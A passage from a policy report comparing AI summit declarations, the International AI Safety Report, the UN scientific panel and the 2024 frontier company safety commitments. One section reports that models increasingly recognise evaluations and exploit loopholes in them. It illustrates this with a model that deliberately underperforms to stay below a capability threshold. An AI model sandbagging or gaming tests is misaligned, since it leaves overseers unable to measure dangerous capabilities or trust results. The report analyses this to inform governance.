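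The Paris statement does not contain the word "threshold" or mention severe risks, biological or chemical weapons, or models that evade oversight. Its signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety and wrote that they "note the voluntary commitments launched there". Of the 27 countries whose ministers had made the plan, 21 signed the Paris statement. They did not record whether the proposals were late or had been dropped.

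There are several possible reasons. In July 2024, six weeks after Seoul, British voters replaced the government that had started the summits. The Trump administration took office in January 2025, three weeks before Paris. France, as host of the Paris summit, preferred to focus on public-interest AI, jobs, energy and investment. Some officials may also have concluded that the science was not ready for agreed numbers. It is hard to say how much each of these mattered.

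Whatever the reason, nothing protected the plan if governments changed their minds. The ministers did not assign it to a particular body or say who would present the proposals, and the Paris host had no duty to put them on the agenda. The plan lapsed when the next summit text left it out. Nobody had to propose dropping it, whereas a party to the ozone treaty would have to propose dropping a scheduled cut.

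The idea of thresholds survived mainly in the Seoul company commitments, in which each company promised to set its own.

### The four sets of texts side by side

The table sets out the main differences. The Seoul column combines the leaders' declaration and the ministers' statement.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risks from frontier AI | Misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology | Chemical and biological weapons; evasion of human oversight | None | None |
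| Typical verbs | "resolve", "affirm", "encourage" | "recognize", "affirm", "plan" | "recognize", "commend", "note" | "recognize", "take note" |
| Dated task for governments | None | Threshold proposals before Paris | None | None |
| Earlier summits mentioned | None to mention | Bletchley | Bletchley and Seoul | None |
| Next summit mentioned | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Countries | 28 | 10 (leaders), 27 (ministers) | 58 | 90 |
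| Organisations | EU | EU | EU, African Union Commission | EU, International Fund for Agricultural Development |
| United States | Signed | Signed both | Did not sign | Endorsed |
| United Kingdom | Signed | Signed both | Did not sign | Endorsed |
| China | Signed | Signed neither | Signed | Endorsed |

The treatment of severe risk changed most. At Bletchley, governments wrote of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. In Seoul, they were more specific about how such harm might come about. In Paris, the only risk they promised to keep addressing was the risk to "information integrity", roughly the spread of false or manipulated content. The New Delhi declaration has a short section on "Secure and Trusted AI" but never uses the words "safe" or "safety". Singh and colleagues describe a shift from existential risk at Bletchley to "secure and trusted AI" in New Delhi.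 That fits the general discussion around the summits, though the Bletchley declaration never uses the word "existential".

The verbs became weaker too. At Bletchley, governments "resolve" to do something four times, such as intensify their cooperation on frontier risks. In New Delhi, they "take note" of something six times, usually a charter, platform or playbook from the summit itself. The UN General Assembly decided in 2001 that "takes note of" and "notes" express neither approval nor disapproval in its documents. The AI summits do not follow UN rules, but most of the people who negotiate their texts know the convention. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the New Delhi Declaration, once in the Paris statement, and not at all in the Bletchley and Seoul texts.

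None of the texts places a firm duty on governments. The closest is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers "recognize our role to establish frameworks" for managing the risks of frontier models in their own countries. They also recognised their growing role in promoting credible outside evaluations of models that could pose severe risks. Citizens of the 27 countries could quote those lines and ask what their governments had done about them. The New Delhi endorsers recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and "appropriate policy frameworks", wording that almost any policy would satisfy.

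This comparison treats the declarations as drafts of a single agreement, although each host chose a different theme. A text about access to AI need not repeat everything that governments have said about biological weapons, and leaving a promise out does not cancel it. This objection is fair for any one text but weaker for the whole sequence, because the summits have no permanent rulebook that keeps earlier promises in force. Governments can show that they still hold to a promise only by repeating it, and they stopped repeating the ones about severe risk after May 2024.

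The New Delhi text was also practically finished before the summit began. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft that the Council's secretariat sent to national delegations on 10 February, nine days before the date in the declaration. The final version differs only in corrections to the English and in the list of endorsers. Diplomats usually settle a text in advance, and proposals for ozone adjustments circulate six months ahead, but this leaves the summit with little to decide. A government that arrived in New Delhi with new evidence of danger had no obvious way to get it into the declaration.

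### Which governments signed

Of the 28 original Bletchley countries, 18 also signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, the Paris statement and the New Delhi Declaration. They include France, Germany, Japan, India, South Korea and Switzerland. The United States, the UK and China are not among them. Bletchley and New Delhi were the only summits where all three signed.

The US and UK refused to sign in Paris for different reasons. Besides Vance's warning about regulation, the US reportedly objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and to references to inclusivity and diversity, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. The UK complained that the text was vague, and Reuters quoted a spokesperson for the prime minister saying the UK would only ever sign up to initiatives "in the UK’s national interest". A single redraft would have struggled to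 satisfy both governments, because the US wanted less international governance in the text while the UK said it wanted something more definite.

A year later the US endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, in the same week that Michael Kratsios told the summit that his government rejected centralised international oversight of AI. The two positions are consistent, because the endorsers agreed to work together "while respecting national sovereignty" and every initiative they mentioned was optional. The endorsement therefore shows that the US was willing to stay in the summit series, but does not suggest that it had become more willing to accept limits.

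The British position is harder to explain. The UK turned down the Paris statement as too vague, then endorsed an even vaguer text. The two texts alone do not show why. Perhaps the government cared more about relations with India, or about standing with the US on both occasions.

China signed at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi. It attended the ministers' meetings in Seoul but stayed out of the agreements there, which included the only text with a plan for thresholds. Any thresholds from that plan would have lacked the agreement of the main rival to the American developers. China does not seem to simply prefer weak texts, because the Bletchley Declaration, which it signed, contains the strongest language on catastrophic harm.

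This report uses the Indian foreign ministry's count of 92 endorsers for the New Delhi Declaration, made up of 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Some lower counts cover only countries. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported 86 countries on the day the text appeared, and Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) gave 89 a few days later. Colombia seems to have joined after the three latecomers that IANS named, because it is on the ministry's list but not on the shorter one from the Embassy of India in Belgrade.

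### The company commitments made in New Delhi

On 19 February, 13 developers announced their own promises in New Delhi, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*, an analysis by a consultancy, names eleven of them. Seven had also signed the Seoul company commitments: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere. The other four are the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket.

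The promised usage statistics should give policymakers better evidence on the effects of AI, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*. This would fill a real gap, because a ministry that wants to know whether AI is replacing clerks or helping them needs usage data that only the companies have. The promise to test models across languages and cultures also addresses a real gap, since a model that performs well in English may do badly in Tamil.

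Neither commitment tightens the 2024 pledges, as a ratchet would require, because the two sets of pledges cover different subjects. A developer could keep both New Delhi promises by publishing a usage report and adding twenty languages to its tests, even while raising its threshold for biological risk. The New Delhi signatories left their Seoul promises in place without reviewing or adding to them.

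Testing in more languages might still help with safety indirectly. Researchers have often found that a model's safeguards work less well in languages with little training data, so a dangerous request that the model refuses in English may succeed in another language. Companies that test more widely will probably find some of these failures, but their own safety frameworks determine whether they have to fix them.

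### The host's control and the network of institutes

Because the series has no secretariat, much depends on the host, which pays for most of the organisation and prepares the declaration, with comments from other governments. The names of the meetings also reflect the host's influence. The British called theirs the AI Safety Summit, the French chose AI Action Summit and the Indians AI Impact Summit, while the Swiss have chosen the neutral Geneva AI Summit.

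The series continues because governments keep volunteering to host. In January 2026 Switzerland said that it was willing to host the next summit and had secured the money, but it left the final decision to the meeting in Delhi, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) reported that President Guy Parmelin announced in Delhi on 19 February that Geneva would be the venue. Relying on volunteers has worked well enough for finding hosts, with Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates now in line, but the summits have no equivalent of the ozone secretariat to track what governments have promised.

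The nearest thing to a standing body is the network of government AI safety institutes. It originated in the Seoul Statement of Intent, in which leaders of ten countries and the EU expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US held their first meeting as members in San Francisco in November 2024. Since then they have run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same model and compare results, partly to find out whether differences come from the model or from their methods.

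In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. Its two best-known members had already dropped "safety" from their own names. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Both still test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, so the new names are weak evidence that their work has changed.

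The network's work is technical. Its members can develop a common way of measuring whether a model helps with a cyberattack, and without that an international threshold would mean little. The ozone regime's expert panels play a similar role, but they report to a meeting that must consider their findings and can act on them. The institutes have no such meeting, and a summit host can decide whether to invite them to speak. China was not a founding member, so the network also represents a narrower group of countries than the New Delhi Declaration.

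The network of testing bodies has nonetheless lasted through the change of government in Washington, unlike the threshold plan. A small group of such bodies with regular work and their own budgets seems easier to keep going than a promise in a ministerial statement. If the summits ever produce a measurable obligation, it will probably rely on methods this network has worked out.

### Wider membership as a gain

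Some governments see the record more favourably. The Australian government's *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* describes the Paris text as building on the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. On this view, the early summits dealt with safety among a fairly small group, and the later ones brought in more countries and a wider set of concerns. The number of countries endorsing the summit declaration more than tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, and dozens of them had never signed an AI summit text before.

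Strict rules that cover only today's leading developers would leave other countries free to host new developers, just as uncontrolled CFC production in developing countries could have undone cuts elsewhere. Governments that feel excluded from the early discussions may refuse to accept rules that others have written. Many of the newer participants also have more immediate worries than a rogue model, such as whether they can afford computing power or whether AI works in their languages, and they have little reason to attend a meeting where these aren't discussed.

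The summits also give governments somewhere to negotiate, as the Vienna Convention did for ozone. If an AI accident or a new scientific finding suddenly made governments willing to accept strict rules, a summit series that already included the US and China would save time. This is probably the best argument for continuing the meetings even when the declarations are weak.

The comparison with Vienna is imperfect because the convention's members already had a procedure for creating binding controls, whereas the governments at the AI summits would first have to agree on one. Endorsing the New Delhi Declaration also creates no obligations, unlike joining the Montreal Protocol, which committed countries to limits and reporting duties. The increase from 58 countries to 90 may therefore reflect a less demanding text as much as a greater interest in governing AI. On the day the declaration was released,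 Dawn reported that critics called it too generic to protect the public.

Wider membership could even make tightening harder. The summits work by consent, so each additional government can object to a stricter text or stay out of it. The parties to the ozone treaty faced the same difficulty as their numbers grew, but they could vote if they failed to reach consensus.

### Plans for Geneva

The Swiss Federal Office of Communications published the most recent official description of the 2027 summit on 14 August 2026. The two priorities it lists are to use AI as "a driver for prosperity and progress for all" and to foster trustworthy, responsible and safe use, so the word "safe" is back in the host's plans. Preparatory events called Road to Geneva will be open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. The Swiss have deliberately left the framework open enough to respond to developments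 in AI, and they have not announced a review of earlier declarations or a plan for thresholds.

The Swiss Federal Council, the country's seven-member government, put the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs. It also promised that sponsors would have no influence on the agenda or the political outcomes. Albert Rösti, the minister whose department leads the preparations, had said in July that his priorities were to involve developing countries, connect rule-making better with science and practical uses, and make AI governance "operational", La Télé reported.

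Many members of the Swiss parliament want more than this. *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (Schurter, 2026) reports that by early October, members of the National Council, the lower house, from all parliamentary groups were demanding that the summit centre on global AI risks. They have pursued this through motions, which oblige the Federal Council to act if both chambers pass them.

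On 13 November, Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reported that the Federal Council had rejected a motion for international rules on severe AI risks, although it shared part of the motion's aim. Less than two weeks later, the Green politician Andrey (2026) wrote in *Parldigi direkt* that the Federal Council, after some hesitation, was recommending a cross-party motion that calls for an ambitious summit and the money to pay for it. Andrey is campaigning for that motion and has an interest in presenting it as a success. Still, the Federal Council seems more willing to promise an ambitious summit than to commit itself to rules.

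Andrey proposes an international basis for dealing with extreme AI risks, like those that already exist for nuclear energy, large banks and chemical and biological hazards. He also wants standards and independent testing, because developers now largely test their own models. He wants Geneva to follow the example of Basel, where central banks and supervisors have negotiated common rules for banks since the 1970s. Those rules are not legally binding either, but the supervisors who write them can apply them in their own countries, a power that diplomats at an AI summit generally lack.

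The Swiss are also collecting views from outside government. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) synthesises proposals from a roundtable and 55 written submissions, 52 of them with substantive answers, to help the organisers plan. The proposals came from people who chose to respond, so the roadmap cannot show how much support those proposals have among governments.

In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General called for a tighter timetable, urging countries to establish AI safety safeguards within a year, as Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported. Geneva is the only summit in the series due in that period. As host, Switzerland could put the Seoul threshold plan back on the agenda, name a body to prepare proposals and ask governments to fix a date for considering them. Unless governments also agree to carry this work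 over from one summit to the next, the plan could drop off the agenda again when the United Arab Emirates hosts in 2028.

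## Whether the scientific report can trigger tighter commitments

The International AI Safety Report could help tighten AI commitments, as the expert panels did for ozone, but only if people with the power to change the rules have to address its findings.

### How Bengio's group writes the report

The UK government commissioned the report and owns the copyright. Nine of the 14 people in the secretariat for the 2026 edition worked at the UK AI Security Institute, and the other five at Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. The founding rules, in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), contain no budget and no formula for countries to share costs. The UK has said it will run the secretariat until governments agree on a permanent international host. Until then, a British government that lost interest could end the series without breaking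 any agreement.

An Expert Advisory Panel comments on the drafts. The EU, the UN, the OECD and the 30 countries invited to Bletchley could each nominate one member. The July 2025 membership list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice included Canada's chief science adviser, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Sony's chief technology officer and a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce.

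Outside specialists read the early drafts. A group of senior academics, the panel, and reviewers from companies and civil society then comment on a consolidated version. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the company reviewers of the second report. The writers decide which comments to accept. If panel members disagree, Bengio makes the final decision, and a member who still objects can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix.

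No government can therefore veto the text. The UK government said it had drawn on the practice of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but the IPCC's member governments approve its summaries for policymakers line by line.

The founding rules also require the report to be neutral on policy and make no recommendations, and every edition has complied. The panel members' only task after publication is to share and promote the findings in their own countries.

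### The editions and the countries behind them

The interim edition came out on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit. The first full report followed in January 2025. The founding rules provided for only these two publications, with the second due by the end of 2024, and required the secretariat to look into options for continuing.

By the autumn of 2025 an annual report was too slow to keep up with AI. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained that they were therefore adding shorter "key updates" between editions. The first, which the Australian government's *First key update* (2025) dates to 15 October, covered new capabilities and their risks. The second, in November, covered safeguards and risk management. The second full report appeared in early February 2026, and no later edition seems to have come out by the start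 of December.

Governments "back" the report in a fairly weak sense. They nominate someone who gives technical feedback, but being listed as a backer does not mean a government has accepted any of the findings. Each edition carries a disclaimer that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

The United States backed the first full report but not the second. Its Commerce Department nominee was still on the panel list in July 2025, and the panel still had 30 countries in the November update. The February 2026 list has 29, with only the US missing. Bengio confirmed that the US had declined to support the final version, although it had commented on earlier drafts. The Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment. China stayed on the panel throughout.

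American academics and companies continued to write and review the report, so its quality probably did not suffer much. But the United States, which has most of the leading developers, no longer has a panel member whose job is to promote the findings at home.

### Biological weapons, from May 2024 to February 2026

In the interim edition, Bengio's group found no strong evidence that the models of the time made dangerous pathogens easier to obtain than the internet already did. In the January 2025 edition, it reported that a leading developer had raised its own rating of the biological weapons risk from low to medium.

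In November 2025 the evidence was more worrying. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all put stronger safeguards on new models, and that the companies' tests before release could not rule out the models helping someone create a biological weapon. The second full report repeated this and specified that the concern was about models giving novices meaningful help.

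Government statements became less specific about chemical and biological weapons as the scientific report's evidence grew stronger. Ministers in Seoul named these weapons in their plan for thresholds, days after the report's interim edition had found little evidence of the danger. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi Declaration mentions them, though each followed an edition with stronger evidence than the one before. If the report had been driving the declarations, they should have become more specific about biological risk.

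The foreword to the second report, by India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, commends thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the "if-then" commitments that tie safeguards to them. Neither appears in the declaration that India's government guided through the summit later that month.

The companies changed their conduct, but the report does not seem to have been the reason. The three developers acted on their own tests, under their own safety frameworks, and Bengio's group later described what they had done. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments added no new duty in response to any edition of the report.

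### Models that recognise a test

In the second full report, Bengio and colleagues also write that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release, which directly affects company thresholds.

Suppose a company promises extra protections once a model correctly answers 60 out of 100 questions about fixing failed laboratory experiments. A new model can answer 75, but it recognises that it is being tested and gets 20 of those wrong on purpose. It scores 55, and the company releases it under ordinary precautions. The company has kept its promise as written, even though the model's actual ability is over the threshold.

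In an arrangement with regular reviews, this would be a strong reason to revise the rules on testing. The New Delhi Declaration, dated about two weeks after the report came out, has nothing on the subject. The problem has continued. OpenAI said in December 2026 that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* news page.

### Influence outside the summits

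The report has had clearer effects on lawmakers who had no obligation to use it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July 2026 discussion among AI policy specialists. Participants said that the incident-reporting provisions of SB 53, California's frontier AI law, draw partly on the report, and that the report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law. The remarks were anonymous and the summary does not name the Chinese provisions, so the claim about Chinese law is weaker evidence than the claim about SB 53.

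Researchers also use the scientific report. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a list of priorities agreed by academics, developers and officials, takes many of its proposals from the report.

In each case somebody chose to use the evidence. California's legislators could have ignored the report, and other legislatures have. This kind of influence can lead to binding law, which the summits have never done, but it is strongest in places that already want to regulate.

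### The steps from evidence to limits

The table sets the AI process against the ozone regime.

| Step | Ozone regime | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to assess | In the treaty | None; a summit mandate and a UK commission |
| Frequency | At least every four years | Roughly yearly, with two updates in 2025 |
| Evidence on the danger | Panels on atmospheric science and environmental effects | Chapters on capabilities and risks |
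| Evidence on what industry can manage | Panel on technology and economics | Chapter on safeguards and company practice |
| Who must consider the results | The parties | Nobody |
| What they can then change | Limits on listed chemicals | There are no common limits |

The AI report is published more often than the ozone panels' assessments, and it probably has to be. It also draws on broad scientific expertise, with more than 100 experts contributing to the second edition.

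There is less evidence on what standards industry can meet. Governments could use the ozone panels' 1991 finding on a faster CFC phase-out directly to set a date. Bengio's group reports instead on how well safeguards work. Its November 2025 update found that skilled attackers given ten attempts could still get past a model's safeguards about half the time. This shows that current protection is poor, but not how soon developers could meet a stricter standard or what it would cost them. The group could hardly have estimated either, because governments had not proposed a standard to assess.

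Nobody has to consider the report, which is the most obvious gap. At the New Delhi summit, Bengio discussed it in a one-hour session with Singapore's digital minister, the head of the UK AI Security Institute and others, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). The session took place on 20 February, a day after the declaration's date.

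The timing makes this worse, because the editions have come out between four days and about two weeks before a summit, when diplomats have nearly finished the text. In the ozone regime, the panels start work and proposals circulate long before the parties meet. An AI report published in the autumn before a spring summit would at least reach governments while they were still drafting.

Even so, a duty to consider the report would achieve little while governments have no common limits to tighten. Suppose the Seoul ministers had agreed in Paris that developers must protect a model's weights to a certain standard once the model gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon, and had promised to review that rule within a year of each edition of the report. After the finding of February 2026, they would have had to meet by February 2027 and decide, on the record, whether to keep the rule,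 tighten it or drop it.

### The case for keeping scientists away from decisions

Bengio defended the separation of science and policy in July 2026, while presenting the first report of a UN scientific panel he co-chairs. That panel also makes no recommendations. He told reporters that making them would leave its work very politicised and damage its ability to provide evidence. His co-chair, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, said that leaving out prescriptions makes the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila", according to the UN transcript of the briefing.

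This argument is sensible because scientists who disagree about regulation can still agree on what a model did in a test, and a minister who opposes regulation can't easily dismiss their report as lobbying. Neutrality may also have helped keep China and 28 other countries on Bengio's panel while relations between several of them were poor.

The scientific report did not keep the support of the United States, which also objected to the UN panel. The US representative said the country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, the Inquirer reported. The panel cannot make rules, so the US seems to object less to its evidence than to where an international process might lead.

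Governments can also have a duty to consider the findings while the science stays separate from their decisions, as they do under the ozone regime. They could promise to discuss each edition of the AI report at the following summit without changing the scientists' text.

Governments can leave the final wording to Bengio because little depends on it. But if a finding could lead to a stricter rule for their own companies, they would have more reason to fight over sentences and to nominate loyal experts.

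The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) accepted that drawback in exchange for political support. It suggested that the UN panel have an Advisory Council able to amend the report's language and approve the final version, by a two-thirds majority if the council could not reach consensus. Governments might find it harder to ignore a text approved this way, but the council could also tone down an unwelcome finding. The UN did not adopt the idea.

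Bengio's advocacy complicates the argument that the reports are neutral. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, delivered on 23 September 2026, he said that AI agents had recently acted in dangerous ways against instructions, and urged the Council to act. The rules cover what goes into the reports and do not stop Bengio, as chair, from campaigning elsewhere. Still, a government that dislikes the evidence can cite such speeches as a reason to doubt it.

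### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN has built something closer to the ozone arrangement. In August 2025 the General Assembly created both the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, without a vote. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel's remit excludes military AI. It produces one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year and may add thematic briefs.

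The panel must present its annual report at the Dialogue, a yearly meeting of up to two days that is open to every UN member state. The AI summits have no such rule. The panel's co-chairs can also brief the General Assembly up to twice a year.

The General Assembly appointed the members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026, and they published a preliminary report on 1 July. Ressa said they wrote it in about a month and a half and that it was the minimum they could all agree on. Its central warning, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Parts of the report dated quickly. Ressa cited a rise in the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. In November Anthropic reported 74.2 per cent for its model Claude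 Fable 5.2 with access to tools.

At the launch, Ressa told reporters that states would do the prescribing at the Dialogue in Geneva the following week. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said more cautiously that the meeting would "begin to turn science into shared action", according to the UN text of his speech. The governments heard the panel's findings on 6 and 7 July but made no new promises.

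The Dialogue gives governments a scheduled meeting where they hear the evidence, but they do not have to respond to the findings, and the Dialogue has no limits to adjust. Many governments also came with other priorities. Tanner and colleagues note that in the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The US sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

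The two scientific reports partly overlap. Both cover biological risks, effects on jobs and threats to human autonomy, and Bengio helps lead both. To reduce the duplication, his group narrowed the second International AI Safety Report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The UN panel covers much more, including education, human rights and child safety, and the whole General Assembly supports its mandate. The AI Safety Report examines in more depth the severe risks for which the Seoul ministers wanted thresholds. The UN panel also plans a brief on how well different governance instruments work, which could provide some of the missing evidence on what rules can achieve.

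The next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, has a slightly stronger mandate. Its co-chairs are to consult governments and agree "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance, which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the agreement that led to both the Dialogue and the scientific panel. A common understanding that governments should set thresholds for severe risk would revive the plan they dropped after Seoul, this time with a panel that reports every year.

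The arrangement may not last long enough for the scientific report to trigger tighter commitments. The General Assembly can decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue at its session that opens in September 2027. Participants in the July discussion noted that the panel has a three-year remit, while the Dialogue is due to meet only once more. If governments do not renew the Dialogue, the panel could still be writing reports after the only meeting where they must be presented no longer exists.

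## What the 2024 company commitments require and how far they were met

Governments have not agreed on common limits that the scientific reports could inform, so any limits on frontier models have had to come from developers, who promised to set some in the Seoul company commitments. The text archived by AGORA has an introduction, eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes", and a few definitions.

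### The eight paragraphs

Paragraphs I to V fall under the first outcome, that companies identify, assess and manage risks effectively. In paragraph I, companies promise to assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should also consider test results from outsiders, such as their home governments, as appropriate. The assessment before deployment is therefore a firm promise, but each company decides whether to assess risks earlier and whose results to use.

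In Paragraph II, the core of the agreement, companies commit to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to monitor how close their models come to those thresholds. They should explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples of situations that would pose intolerable risk. Under the agreement's definitions, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

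Each company decides for itself what is intolerable, but the companies agreed to define their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments as appropriate. They also agreed to align the thresholds with relevant international agreements that their home governments have joined. If the Seoul ministers had gone on to agree thresholds for severe risk, this commitment would have given companies a reason to adopt them. Because the ministers let that plan lapse, companies have little to align with except older treaties, such as the bans on biological and chemical weapons.

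The definitions also let companies base thresholds on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other factors. One company might set its threshold at the point where a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, while another might set it where the estimated chance of a mass-casualty attack exceeds one in 10,000 a year. Both companies would comply, but nobody could tell which threshold was stricter.

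In paragraph III, companies promise to explain how they will choose and apply safeguards, such as changing a model's behaviour or protecting its unreleased weights.

Under the pause commitment in Paragraph IV, when a model reaches a threshold, the company will continue developing or deploying it only if it judges that the remaining risk, after safeguards, stays below that threshold. "In the extreme", companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risks below the thresholds. This is the strongest promise from the summits. It covers development as well as release, which matters because someone could steal a dangerous model before its release. In the UK government's announcement, Bengio particularly welcomed the promise to halt models that present extreme risks until companies can make them safe.

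Because each company judges its own compliance, outsiders would see a clear breach only if a company announced that a model exceeded the company's own threshold and then released it anyway. A company that doesn't want to stop can more easily set a high threshold or rate its safeguards as adequate.

Paragraph V commits companies to keep investing in their ability to meet the preceding commitments, and to take account of emerging best practice, standards and science. Paragraph VI, on accountability, commits them to follow the first five paragraphs, assign staff and resources, and review their internal governance "continuously". The commitments set no dates for this review.

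The last two paragraphs concern transparency. In paragraph VII, companies promise to publish how they are carrying out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the public benefit. They should share the withheld details with trusted actors, as appropriate. In paragraph VIII, they promise to explain "how, if at all" outsiders help to assess the risks, the framework and the company's compliance with it, so a company that involves no outsiders can satisfy this paragraph by saying so.

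### The sentence that lets approaches evolve

The closest thing to a review clause is in the introduction. The companies' approaches to meeting the three outcomes "may evolve in the future" because the science is changing. A company that changes its approach commits to publishing an update explaining why.

This leaves each company free to revise its framework at any time or never, without consulting the other signatories. No scientific finding obliges it to act, and although it must give reasons, it doesn't need anyone to accept them. Companies have used this freedom often. METR's *Published company policies*, an index kept by a non-profit that tests AI models, lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023.

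The companies also did not say whether their approaches should become stricter over time. Under the Paris climate agreement, each new national pledge is at least supposed to go beyond the previous one. Suppose a developer has promised to stop if a model gives novices "significant" help with a biological weapon. Its next model gives that much help, and the available safeguards are inadequate. The developer publishes a new framework that raises the threshold to "decisive" help, says the old wording was too cautious, and releases the model. It can reasonably claim to have kept its Seoul promises.

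The sentence may apply even more broadly. The companies wrote of their approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", which suggests that all eight paragraphs may evolve, including the promise not to develop or deploy. Only the three outcomes would then stay fixed, and these are very general: managing risks effectively, being accountable and being appropriately transparent.

On a narrower reading, a company may change how it carries out a commitment but may not abandon it. The UK government's announcement fits this reading better, because it added no qualification to the promise not to deploy. But the companies gave nobody the authority to decide which reading is correct.

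There was a good case for some flexibility. Anna Makanju of OpenAI said at the time that the company particularly welcomed the commitments' emphasis on refining approaches as the science develops. Tests from 2024 would be of little use on the models of 2026, so promising to keep using them would have wasted companies' time. But companies could have stayed free to change their tests while promising not to raise their thresholds. They could also have let outsiders approve any loosening.

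### One deadline and nobody to judge the results

Each company had to publish its framework by the Paris summit, the only deadline in the commitments. The companies did not promise a second version, an annual report or an account of their progress at later summits. The British and South Korean governments announced the pledges, but neither they nor the companies named a body to receive the frameworks, judge them or follow up with a company that published nothing. The parties to the ozone treaty, by contrast, report their figures to a secretariat every year.

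MLex (2025) reported that four companies joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened: NVIDIA, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. This gave them three days to meet a deadline that the other companies had known about for almost nine months.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, graded the original 16 signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker and published the results nine days after the deadline. It found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, breaks the results down into six companies that had met the commitments in full, four that had met them in part, and six that had fallen short.

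By that count, six companies had done everything they promised, but none of them earned more than a B-, so a mediocre framework was evidently enough to satisfy the pledge. The Midas Project graded quality by its own judgement, and it found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

### Who has published a framework

More companies published frameworks after the deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 12 published frameworks among the 20 signatories. The table shows each signatory's status in December 2025.

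| | Signed in May 2024 | Signed in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework for severe risks | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA |
| Published a different kind of document | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | MiniMax, 01.AI |

Counts of the companies that broke the pledge differ because of IBM and Samsung. IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR does not count either document as a framework for severe risks, but it lists only six other companies as having published nothing. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) counts eight signatories that failed to honour the commitment,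 including IBM and Samsung. The count of eight seems right, since the companies promised a framework "focused on severe risks" and neither document is one.

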